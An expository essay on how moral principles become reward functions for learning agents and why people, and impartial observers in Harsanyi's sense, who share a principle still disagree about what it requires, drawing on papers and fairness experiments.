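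The researchers compared several remedies under which agents scored 34 to 35 points in the game. An agent trained with a small fixed penalty killed more than one creature in 13.8% of games. The rate was 1.3% with a penalty that adjusted itself during training to keep average kills below a target, and 0.4% with a reward that stopped counting the game's points once the agent had killed more than one creature. In the worst tenth of games, the three agents averaged 2.20, 1.14 and 1.04 kills.

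The fixed penalty in this comparison was weak, because the agent lost 1 point per kill while Singh and colleagues put the benefit of a kill at about 2.5 points. With strong penalties, every method reduced kills to nearly zero and lowered the score by about 16%. A weight high enough to deter all violations, which ethical embedding is designed to find, therefore largely avoids the problem. The problem returns when a designer tolerates a few violations, because a weighted sum can't limit how many occur in the same game.

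### How different principles become different rewards

The apple gatherers earned their ethical reward for particular acts, but such a reward can also be calculated from how well everyone is doing. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* presents RAWL·E, a design that uses maximin, Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Four agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. An agent's well-being depends on how long its health and its berries would keep it alive. Agents earn an extra reward of 0.4 for any action that raises the lowest well-being in the group.

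The paper describes the matching penalty in two ways. In its formula, an agent loses 0.4 if its action lowers the minimum. In its account of the experiments, an agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum and didn't, which is a much more demanding version of maximin. Under both versions, the reward depends only on the direction of the change, not its size, so saving a neighbour from starvation earns no more than giving it a slight boost.

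When each agent had its own plot and some plots were richer than others, the maximin term halved the Gini index of well-being from 0.20 to 0.10. The lowest well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the total rose from 51.50 to 59.80. The agents without the term already received a reward for throwing berries to others, which makes the comparison more convincing. The worst-off agent and the group as a whole also ate more berries, but those differences were not statistically significant.

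Two of the same researchers, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), combined three principles in a design called PriENE, described in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. After each action, the agent checks whether three quantities have improved: total well-being (utilitarianism), the lowest individual well-being (maximin) and the sum of everyone's distances from the average (egalitarianism). Each check gives a positive, negative or zero score, and the agent adds the mean of the three scores to its ordinary reward.

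Suppose three agents have 2, 5 and 8 berries, and well-being is just the number of berries. The agent with 8 has these options, among others:

| Action of the richest agent | Result | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give one berry to the poorest | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Pick a new berry | 2, 5, 9 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Throw two berries away | 2, 5, 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

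Sharing gets the highest score, as most people would want. But wasting two berries scores the same as picking one, because lower inequality makes up for the loss.

In simulations where some agents could gather only a scarce colour of berry, the averages were:

| Agents' principle | Gini index | Fewest berries | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
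| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

Maximin agents had the highest total, and egalitarian agents did the most for the worst-off. Utilitarian agents, which were supposed to maximise the total, came third on it. One possible explanation is that few actions change the position of the worst-off agent, so a maximin learner gets little feedback, while almost any action changes how equal the group is. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary, and some of the gaps are very small, but they are a reason to test what agents learn instead of inferring it from the name of the principle.

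Moral rewards can also be based on rules or virtues. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. A designer could reward an agent for the sum of both payoffs (utilitarian), penalise it for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round (deontological), give it a bonus for every act of cooperation (the virtue of kindness), or reward it for equal payoffs (the virtue of fairness). If the moral term is large enough, all four agents cooperate with a partner who always cooperates. They differ when they meet someone who always defects:

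| Moral reward | Response to a constant defector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperate | The payoffs add up to 4 instead of 2 |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | Defect | There is no penalty, and defecting pays 1 instead of 0 |
| Bonus for cooperating | Cooperate | The bonus doesn't depend on the partner |
| Reward for equal payoffs | Defect | Both players get 1 |

A designer who tested these agents only with cooperative partners would conclude that they all had the same morality.

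### When nobody knows which theory is right

A designer who is unsure which moral theory an agent should follow can give each theory a credence, a probability that it is correct, and add up the theories' rewards, weighted by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that this works only if the theories measure value on the same scale.

One of their examples is the lever version of the trolley problem, with five people in the trolley's path. Utilitarianism assigns −1 to diverting the trolley towards one person and −5 to doing nothing. A deontological theory that counts only harm the agent causes assigns −1 and 0. If the agent has 50% credence in each theory, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so it diverts the trolley. But the deontological theory's unit is arbitrary, like the units of the two travellers' utilities. If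 we multiply that theory's numbers by ten, diverting scores −5.5 and doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent does nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore let the theories vote. In one version, Nash voting, every theory gets the same number of votes, and a separate learner casts them on its behalf. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. This needs no common scale, but the learners vote tactically. When there is only one decision to make, each learner casts all its votes for its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many lives are at stake. Compromise options also lose. When the researchers added the options of pushing a large man in front of the trolley or diverting it towards two people, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing. It almost never diverted the trolley, although that was the second-best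 option for both theories when the group on the track was large.

The other version, variance voting, rescales each theory's values so that they are equally spread out on average, then weights them by credence. It can find compromises and is sensitive to the stakes, but adding an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose the trolley always threatens ten people, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. If it can only divert the trolley or do nothing, it diverts. Suppose it can also press a button that causes a catastrophe, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The catastrophe stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes tiny. After rescaling and weighting, the case for diverting is worth about 0.04 and the case against it about 0.09, so the agent does nothing.

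Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no deterministic voting rule can avoid all such defects, unless it always follows one theory. Two designers who agree on the theories and the credences could therefore still build agents that act differently, if they choose different voting rules. Woodgate and Ajmeri's agents need no common scale because they record only whether each quantity went up or down, but they therefore ignore how large each change is.

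### What a single number leaves out

Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child. The promise was still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you apologise afterwards. If saving the child adds 100 to the reward and breaking the promise subtracts 1, a learning agent receives 99, the same as for a slightly less important rescue with no promise involved. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) objects that such a reward allows for only one sort of moral reason, whereas people usually recognise several, and that an agent which can say only that "it maximized the reward" has not justified what it did.

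They also discuss a 2016 design by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The agent can ask someone first, and if the answer is killing, killing earns a reward of 3. Abel and colleagues may have meant this as a joke, but once the designer enters that number, killing is the right act by the only moral standard the agent has.

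Keeping the rewards separate is a partial remedy. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each virtue its own reward component, which makes the trade-offs visible and lets designers set a minimum for each virtue. Chaput's framework, described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines reinforcement learning with judging agents that use symbolic argument.

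Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, goes further by taking the moral decision out of the reward. Her example is a robot carrying a package over a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the water, and people in the water who will drown unless it saves them. Suppose a designer gives the robot +8 for each rescue and −10 for pushing someone in. The robot then won't push someone in to save one person but will do so to save two, even if the designer never considered that case.

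Dargasz's robot instead learns rules that connect facts with duties. "Someone is drowning" is a reason to rescue them, and "someone is on the bridge" is a reason not to push them off. If the robot can't fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which comes first. The robot learns the rules and their order from a moral judge, who corrects it case by case. If it passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the rule. The robot still needs reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out a rescue. A safety filter can block forbidden moves.

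In the first tests, a prototype learned such rules and acted on them. But a computer program played the judge, so the tests can't show how well the robot would learn from people who contradict one another. Two robots with different judges could also learn opposite priorities. Anyone who read their rules would at least see where they disagreed, which would be much harder with two trained reward-maximisers.

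Dargasz acknowledges that the fixed order neglects consequences and their probabilities. If rescue comes first, the robot will rush across the bridge whether the risk of knocking someone off is 1% or 90%, and whether it can save five people or only one.

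## Would impartial agents arrive at the same utility function?

Two robots that learn from different judges can end up with opposite priorities. The judges may disagree because they have something at stake, or because they each see the world from their own position in it. If the judges could set aside their stakes and positions, they might agree. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would all rank social arrangements by average utility.

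In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) separates two kinds of preference. Subjective preferences are the ones a person actually has, including any concern for other people. Ethical preferences are the ones that person would have if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The two can conflict, as when someone morally disapproves of an unequal distribution of income that benefits them but still wants it, or even fights for it. So two people with identical ethical preferences can act differently if their norm weights differ, but they would have a shared ranking to appeal to when they argued.

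### From an equal chance to an average

The economist William Vickrey had proposed a simpler version in 1945. His observer doesn't know what income he will have, but keeps his own tastes, including his attitude to risk. Observers with different attitudes to risk can therefore still disagree. Suppose two people will either both have an income of 50, or one will have 20 and the other 90. An observer who cares only about expected income picks the unequal society, because its average income is 55. A more cautious observer, who values an income at its square root, picks the equal one, because its average value is higher (7.07 against 6.98).

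Harsanyi's observer also has an equal chance of having anyone's tastes. If he turns out to be a fisherman who loves solitude, he will judge the fisherman's life as the fisherman does. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, sets out what it takes to get from this idea to a formula:

1. The observer can rank positions such as "being A, with A's tastes, under option X" against "being B, with B's tastes, under option Y". Economists call such a ranking extended preferences. It also covers lotteries over positions, and it meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Some function v therefore gives each position a number, and the observer prefers lotteries with a higher expected v.
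2. The observer treats each option as a lottery with an equal chance of being each of the n people. The value of X is then v(X, 1)/n + v(X, 2)/n + … + v(X, n)/n.
3. When the observer compares being A under X with being A under Y, he accepts A's own preference. For a fixed person A, v is therefore a utility function for A, which we can write as u_A.
4. Substituting these functions gives the observer's ranking:

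value of X = (u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … + uₙ(X)) / n

5. All observers have the same extended preferences, so they all use the same v and reach the same ranking.

With a fixed population, ranking outcomes by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by total utility. The addition comes from the formula for expected value, which already applies to anyone who chooses for themselves under risk, so nobody has to assume that adding up people's utilities is fair.

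Some philosophers doubt that the ranking in the first step makes sense, because nobody can become someone else. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think this worry is overblown. People can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, just as they can prefer to be cured while knowing they will stay ill.

The third step is more demanding than it looks. Suppose Neil is a banker and prefers that life to an academic one, while Olga values learning far above money. If Olga were asked whether she would rather be Neil the banker or Neil the academic, she might well choose the academic. As Harsanyi's observer, she must not choose on that basis, because she would be replacing Neil's view of his own life with her own.

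### Two impartial observers

Mongin's main target is the fifth step. Without it, the other four establish only that each observer has some average of his own, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Harsanyi's formal exposition leaves the impression that those four are enough.

Suppose option X gives A 10 units of utility and B 4, while Y gives A 6 and B 7. One observer uses these numbers. Another agrees about B but thinks everything in A's life matters half as much to A as the first observer assumes.

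| Position | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| A under X | 10 | 5 |
| B under X | 4 | 4 |
| **Total for X** | **14** | **9** |
| A under Y | 6 | 3 |
| B under Y | 7 | 7 |
| **Total for Y** | **13** | **10** |

The first observer picks X and the second picks Y, although both are impartial and give themselves an equal chance of being A or B. They also agree that A prefers X and B prefers Y. They disagree about which life they would rather have, since the first would most like to be A under X and the second would most like to be B under Y.

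A's choices can't settle which scale to use, because they fit both, as the two travellers' choices did. For this reason, Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, calls Harsanyi's claimed independence from the observer spurious. He points out that an observer who can choose the scales freely can even make one person a dictator. If the second observer counted A's utilities at a hundredth instead of a half, the totals would be 4.1 for X and 7.06 for Y, and B would get his way in almost any conflict with A.

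Hammond's remedy is to let the observer choose the probabilities of becoming each person, as well as the option. For example, the first observer would be indifferent between being A under Y for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of being A under X and a two-thirds chance of being B under X, since a third of 10 plus two thirds of 4 is 6. The second observer would much prefer the lottery, which is worth about 4.3 to him, while being A under Y is worth only 3. Choices like these determine the scale that each observer uses. They also reveal the disagreement, but they give neither observer a reason to change his mind.

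If A and B both preferred X, every observer would pick X, whatever scale he used. As it is, X has the higher total as long as A's utilities count for more than three quarters of their original size, so observers whose scales roughly agreed would often make the same choice. But when people share water or money, one person's gain is usually another's loss, so the choice can depend on the scale.

The observers would still disagree if they used maximin instead of adding utilities. The first would switch to Y, where the worst-off person has 6 instead of 4, and the second would switch to X, where the worst-off has 4 instead of 3. According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the two rules need different kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires only that we can compare gains and losses, such as A's gain of 4 from X with B's gain of 3 from Y, while maximin requires that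 we can tell who is worse off.

### Why an equal chance?

Mongin also questions the second step. Harsanyi reasons that an impartial person ignores who he is, and that this amounts to having an equal chance of being anyone. The move from ignorance to equal probabilities comes from the mathematician Laplace, and statisticians have long disputed it. Many who describe beliefs by probabilities think that someone who knows nothing may hold any probabilities at all.

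If so, even observers who share a scale can choose differently. If the first observer kept his numbers but put the chance of being A at 40% and of being B at 60%, X would be worth 6.4 and Y 6.6, so he would pick Y.

We could require equal probabilities because everyone deserves equal treatment. Mongin doesn't think this would be wrong, but he thinks it weakens the argument. Harsanyi set out to derive equal weights from ignorance, and this requirement would assume them instead. That may not matter much to someone who already believes in equal treatment. But the requirement still wouldn't settle the scales, since both observers in the table use equal probabilities.

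The economist Prasanta Pattanaik suggested in 1968 that society could merge the observers' rankings into one by adding up their moral utility functions, using another of Harsanyi's theorems. In the example, X and Y would each total 23, and any tie-break would depend on how much weight each observer's numbers get, which raises the original problem again among the observers. Mongin also objects that the theorem relies on deferring to whatever everyone prefers, which he doubts is appropriate for moral judgments, and that it fails when the observers disagree about probabilities.

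### Do psychological laws settle the scale?

Harsanyi defends the fifth step with an example. When we want to give a spare Mozart ticket to the friend who would enjoy the concert most, we compare our friends' utilities, and we don't think the answer is arbitrary. He explains such comparisons with a function V(S, R), where S stands for a person's resources and circumstances and R for the psychological characteristics that come from genes, education and experience. All the differences between people are in R, so V, which represents the laws of psychology, is the same for everybody. If our two observers give different numbers for A under X, at least one of them has made a mistake about V or about A.

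Harsanyi admits that we know very little about these laws, and that we will often misjudge people from other cultures. He also describes a group of people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art. An outsider may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few moral or political decisions depend on cases like that.

In his 1955 paper he adds a rule for ordinary cases. If two people don't differ in any way we can observe, we have no grounds for assuming that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same things. The second observer therefore has to point to something about A that justifies the halving. The rule is sensible, but it is weaker when the people do differ, and A and B at least want different things.

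Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that V can't do what Harsanyi needs even if we knew it perfectly. One of his examples concerns addiction. Suppose that the more whisky a person drank yesterday, the more she wants it today. We can represent her preferences today by

utility = (yesterday's whisky × today's whisky) + today's bread

After three glasses yesterday, she would give up three loaves for another glass. But dividing the whole formula by yesterday's whisky gives

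utility = today's whisky + (today's bread ÷ yesterday's whisky)

and she would still give up exactly three loaves for a glass. Now suppose she has two glasses and six loaves today. If yesterday's whisky goes up from one glass to three, her utility rises from 8 to 12 under one formula and falls from 8 to 4 under the other. Both formulas describe her preferences correctly, so neither can tell us whether she is better off for having drunk more yesterday. Yesterday's whisky is a cause of her preferences, and the formulas only represent what she prefers among today's drinks and loaves.

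A person's characteristics play the same part in Harsanyi's V. V gives the right preferences for each set of characteristics, but it would be just as accurate if we stretched or shrank its values separately for each set, for example by halving A's utilities.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought we could avoid this disagreement by making its causes part of what people compare. If upbringing explains why two people want different lives, we include the upbringing in the description of each life, and they should have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replies that he would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and salary, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because he thinks academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Each can know exactly what caused the other's preference, but Broome's history still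 shapes how he compares the two lives, even when the description includes it. He also doubts that either of them must be irrational or badly informed.

Mongin reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing predictions from preferences. Perfect psychologists would all predict that the banker in a fable by La Fontaine is rich and worried, and that the shoemaker is poor and light-hearted. They might even agree on how satisfied each man is. But they could still differ on which man they would rather be, and the banker and the shoemaker might each prefer to be the other.

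These objections seem to me decisive against the claim that shared knowledge produces shared preferences.

Another option remains, which is to compare how well off people are instead of what observers prefer. Mongin grants that impartial observers could agree on that if well-being is an objective quantity. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences, so Harsanyi would need a new argument for averaging. Broome is sure that we can compare different people's well-being, though he doubts that every pair of lives has a correct ranking. If he is right, the facts might rule out counting A's utilities at a hundredth of their value but not determine whether to count them at half or in full.

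### A scale learned from other people

The economist Binmore, in *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, expects agreement for a different reason. He uses the term "empathetic preferences" for how people rank being one person against being another. He thinks social evolution tends to give everybody the same empathetic preferences, which set the standard for comparing utilities. On this view, our two observers would agree if they had grown up in the same society, much as they would agree on how far to stand from a stranger to be polite.

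Binmore also thinks people already use a rough version of Harsanyi's thought experiment to settle small disputes, and that it evolved along with the human race. Seabright (2006) compares the idea to language. Humans may share an instinct for language, but it doesn't determine whether they speak French or Japanese. Similarly, moral rules may have a common deep structure while each culture passes on its own content.

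In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) simulates how a society could come to share a utility scale. Ten families settle an area, each with a random way of farming and a random scale from 1 to 100. A founding myth teaches the farming method and scale of the family whose farming happens to work best. Better farmers have more children, and the children move towards the myth's method and scale as they grow up. The scale has no effect on anyone's success, but it spreads along with the farming method. In one run, the society ended up with scales between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35.

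The convergence depends heavily on the assumption that children learn their scale from the myth. Schulz acknowledges that people might learn only how to express their feelings, so that a stoical culture changes what people show but not what they feel. But if he is right that scales can spread through myths, impartial people may agree with others from their own society but not with people from other societies, even when they all sincerely accept the same principle.

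A shared scale can also be unfair. If a society of landlords and tenants taught everyone to count a tenant's gains at half their size, its impartial observers would all agree, and tenants would lose out in every close case. Binmore defends the thought experiment only on pragmatic grounds, as a tool that nature has supplied and we may as well use. That may be enough for people who want to settle a dispute, but it gives the tenants no reason to think the settlement is just.

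### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a separate doubt about Harsanyi's formula, which would remain even if all observers shared a scale. The utilities in the formula come from choices between lotteries, and they may not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose each person's well-being is the logarithm of their utility. The first observer still picks X, because 10 + 4 is more than 6 + 7. But Y has more total well-being, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, and 6 × 7 is more than 10 × 4. A utilitarian would pick Y, so the observer would not be a utilitarian despite maximising the sum of utilities.

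In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks this dispute is about words. She argues that "well-being" probably had no precise unit before decision theory, so nobody could say whether one improvement in a person's life was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi used lotteries to supply a unit, then asked whether utilitarianism was true when well-being was understood that way. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also side with Harsanyi. They credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up utilities, a step earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

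Greaves's defence covers only the unit within one person's life. She accepts the further criticism that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted sum, in which one person's well-being may count for more than another's. The second observer, who counts A's utilities at half, uses such a weighted sum.

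## Why do people who share a principle disagree about what it requires?

Impartial observers can disagree because they compare lives on different scales, but many disagreements start before any comparison, over what a principle covers. Suppose two doctors accept that they must keep what patients tell them confidential, and a patient says he is going to hurt his brother. One doctor thinks only a court order can release her from the duty. The other thinks the duty doesn't cover threats against a particular person. Only the second doctor warns the brother, though both may know the same facts and care equally about confidentiality.

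The philosopher Henry Richardson (1990), in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, calls this narrowing specification. It adds clauses to a general norm specifying who must act, towards whom, when, where, why or how. To stay faithful to the general norm, whatever the narrower norm requires must be a way of doing what the general norm requires, and the added clauses must be relevant to the general norm. Both doctors' rules meet these two conditions. A rule that protected only the secrets of patients born on a Tuesday would meet the first but not the second.

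Several specifications can pass, so Richardson adds that a good one should also fit the agent's other commitments. The second doctor can say that her version lets her keep confidences and still protect people from harm. But the first doctor may believe that patients stop talking to doctors who make exceptions, and her own version fits that belief better.

Richardson wanted specification to replace weighing one norm against another. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose four principles are a standard framework in medical ethics, adopted specification but kept some weighing. Weighing seems hard to avoid. If the second doctor makes an exception for threats because a life matters more than a secret, she has reached her new rule by weighing the two.

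In later work, Richardson holds that morality itself can leave a question open until people settle it. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes how this happens in three steps. Two people work out how to respect an unclear right that one holds against the other, wider society accepts their solution, and the moral community as a whole ratifies it. On this view, the two doctors can disagree without either being mistaken.

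### From "respect autonomy" to a rule about curtains

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, turn specification into a procedure for engineers. They draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and they want users, carers, lawyers and others to take part. The procedure has five stages:

1. Choose the principles that matter where the agent will work.
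2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle, match it to what the agent can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for concerns that each rule raises.
4. Identify conflicts between norms and resolve them where possible, usually by adding exceptions.
5. Check the extended rule for new concerns, and return to stage 3 if there are any.

Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. One of its principles is respect for the user's autonomy, and following the user's instructions stands in for that principle. The preliminary rule is therefore to open the curtains when the user says so. Open curtains could expose the user to people outside, so an exception tells the robot to leave them closed if the user is undressed, and to explain why. But a refusal could upset the user, which conflicts with the principle of avoiding harm, so a second exception tells the robot to open the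 curtains after all if the user is highly distressed.

Someone applying the same principles could have decided differently at almost every point:

| Point of choice | Decision in the example | Another reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which principles to start from | A list of several, unranked | A single one, such as promoting well-being |
| What stands in for autonomy | Instructions given at the time | Wishes the user recorded in advance |
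| What to do if the user is undressed | Refuse and explain | Warn the user, then obey |
| What counts as undressed | Left open | Naked, or anything short of fully dressed |
| What to do if the user is highly distressed | Open the curtains | Keep them closed and call a carer |
| How to detect distress | Software that analyses voice and face | Ask the user |
| When to stop adding exceptions | After two | After a third, for when the lights are off at night |

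The choices also have to fit the robot's other rules. Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above. On the fourth floor, the robot may therefore undress a user with the curtains open, but if the curtains are closed, it must refuse the same user's request to open them.

Richardson's first test rules out treating the first exception as a specification of the principle of autonomy alone, because leaving the curtains closed against the user's wishes is not a way of respecting her autonomy. Townsend and colleagues say they traded autonomy off against privacy because they consider privacy more important in this setting. A group that agreed with them on what both principles mean could still reject the exception if it gave autonomy more weight.

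They present the example as a proof of concept, so it shows that the procedure can produce a usable rule, but not that two groups of carers and users would produce the same one. They warn that further discussion can expose deeper disagreement than people expected. They also think that nobody can fully specify a principle, because a rule that covered every circumstance would be too long to learn or use.

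Groups sometimes agree on a text because it leaves the contested choice open. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, give the example of a German committee that wrote guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee firmly ruled out distinguishing between people by age or gender. It was less clear about whether a car may injure one person to spare several. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". According to an explanation of the guidelines, a car need not always save its driver, but the driver's well-being can't come last either. Two manufacturers could follow these guidelines and build cars that swerve in opposite directions in the same situation.

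### Three ideals in one experiment

These examples show that people could reasonably read a principle in different ways. To find out whether they do, economists have mostly studied fairness. As in dictator games, they have to separate what a person thinks the norm requires from that person's norm weight.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, tried to estimate both at once. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about $50 at the time). A computer randomly assigned each student a rate of return that doubled or quadrupled any money they invested. The students chose how much to invest, and the researchers paired them and told them how much each had invested and earned. Each student proposed a division of the pair's joint income, and chance determined whose proposal counted.

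Suppose Ida invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while Jon invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide, and the study considers three ideals:

| Ideal | What it rewards | Ida's fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; everyone gets the same | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | The choice of how much to invest | 667 |
| Libertarian | Whatever each person produced | 800 |

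A person's utility from keeping y kroner is

V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where m is the share that the person considers fair, X is the total, γ (gamma) is the weight on money and β (beta) is the weight on fairness. The squared penalty makes compromises possible, and the best amount to keep is m + (γ/β)X, up to a maximum of X.

If Ida is a strict egalitarian whose β is 5 times her γ, she keeps the 500 kroner she considers fair plus another 200, for a total of 700. If she is a liberal egalitarian whose β is 30 times her γ, she considers 667 fair and keeps another 33, which also makes 700. A second pairing can distinguish these two cases. Suppose she and another student each invest 100, and she produces 400 while the other produces 200. Her fair share is then 300 of the 600 kroner under both ideals, but she keeps 420 in the first case and 320 in the second. The experiment therefore had each student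 divide money in two different pairings.

On average, the students offered 27% of the total to the other person. In the best-fitting model, 43.5% of them were strict egalitarians, 38.1% were liberal egalitarians and 18.4% were libertarians. These shares are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, but the model fitted much worse without any one of the three types. The students also varied widely in how much weight they gave fairness. About 35% gave it so little that they usually offered nothing, another 35% mostly acted on their ideal, and the remaining 30% were in between.

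These are estimates for the group. Cappelen and colleagues could not tell which ideal a particular student held, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required. The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the utility function. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu still call it a central unsolved problem to separate people's ideals from the weight they give them. They write that most experiments either remove self-interest or can't separate the two.

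### Luck and merit in sixty countries

Researchers usually remove self-interest by asking people to divide other people's money. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries in *Fairness Across the World* (2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, September 2026). Each participant decided how to divide a $6 bonus between two real workers. Some learned that a lottery had given one worker the whole bonus, and others that the more productive worker had earned it. They could leave the $6 where it was, move $1.50 to the other worker or split it equally. For a third group, a lottery had also assigned the bonus, but half of any money they moved was lost.

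The researchers measured the resulting inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (equality) to 1. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.366 when the bonus came from luck and 0.678 when it came from merit. When redistribution was costly, the average for luck rose to only 0.417. People therefore cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the money lost in correcting it.

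Each person made only one choice, so the researchers had to infer the share of each type by comparing groups. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. If 70% of a country's participants accept inequality based on merit and 30% of a similar group accept inequality based on luck, then 30% are libertarians, who accept both. Another 40%, the difference between the two groups, are meritocrats, who accept inequality only if someone has earned it. The remaining 30% are egalitarians, who accept neither. This assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit.

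Il Sole 24 Ore puts the global shares at about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. The egalitarian share looks too high. If 30% had split a merit bonus equally, the average Gini index for merit could not exceed 0.70, so an average of 0.678 would mean that fewer than 5% of participants chose the compromise of moving $1.50.

The differences between countries are clearer. Bertil Tungodden, an economist who worked on the study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that participants in Norway left the least inequality and those in China the most. Libertarian views were most common in China and India, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people there opposed redistributing gains from luck. Meritocratic views were most common in the West. An earlier comparison of Norway and the United States found similar shares of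 meritocrats, but many more egalitarians in Norway and many more libertarians in the United States.

The participants had nothing to gain, and the researchers told them how the worker got the bonus, so neither self-interest nor disagreement about that fact can easily explain why they divided it differently. But they may have interpreted the fact differently. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything happens for a reason. Someone who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win could count as a libertarian in this study while agreeing with meritocrats that people should get what they deserve.

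People can also disagree about what counts as merit. In the 2007 experiment, the liberal egalitarians rewarded people for choosing to invest more, while the global study's meritocrats rewarded productivity, which depends partly on talent. A person who regards talent as luck could therefore be a liberal egalitarian in the first study and an egalitarian in the second. Three types may also be too few. In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) could not fit 44% of the MBA students they studied into any of them.

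Outside a laboratory, people often have to guess where an inequality came from. Two meritocrats can disagree about whether a banker's salary is fair because one thinks he earns it by working hard and the other thinks he got it by going to the right school. Evidence about the banker might resolve their disagreement, but a more precise principle would not.

Differences in how much weight people give to fairness can explain some disputes, but they don't seem to explain one that Almås and colleagues found among Norwegian 15-year-olds. The teenagers first divided money between two other people, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Those from families with low income and little education were more likely to split it equally. Each teenager then divided 100 kroner with someone who, like them, had earned half of it. All three fairness ideals recommend an equal split here, so any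 difference in how much the groups gave would come from selfishness. The two groups gave similar amounts, which suggests that they differed in what they considered fair but not in how much they cared about fairness.

This also shows a limit of studying people who have no stake. A teenager from a poor family gains nothing by helping a stranger, but may have grown up with a view of fairness that suits people with little money. Almås and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which people who had lost a tournament later redistributed more money to others who had lost one. Their view of fairness could be self-serving, or losing might have taught them how much luck is involved.

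### The same lawsuit from both sides

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested for self-serving judgments using a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Two participants played the motorcyclist and the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to agree, the outcome was the award a Texas judge had chosen after reading the same evidence. Participants received $1 in real money for every $10,000.

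Before negotiating, each participant privately wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and what they thought the judge had awarded. In the first experiment, published in 1993, the motorcyclists' figures for a fair settlement averaged about $17,700 more than the drivers'. Their guesses about the judge's award averaged about $14,500 more, even though participants earned a bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the actual award.

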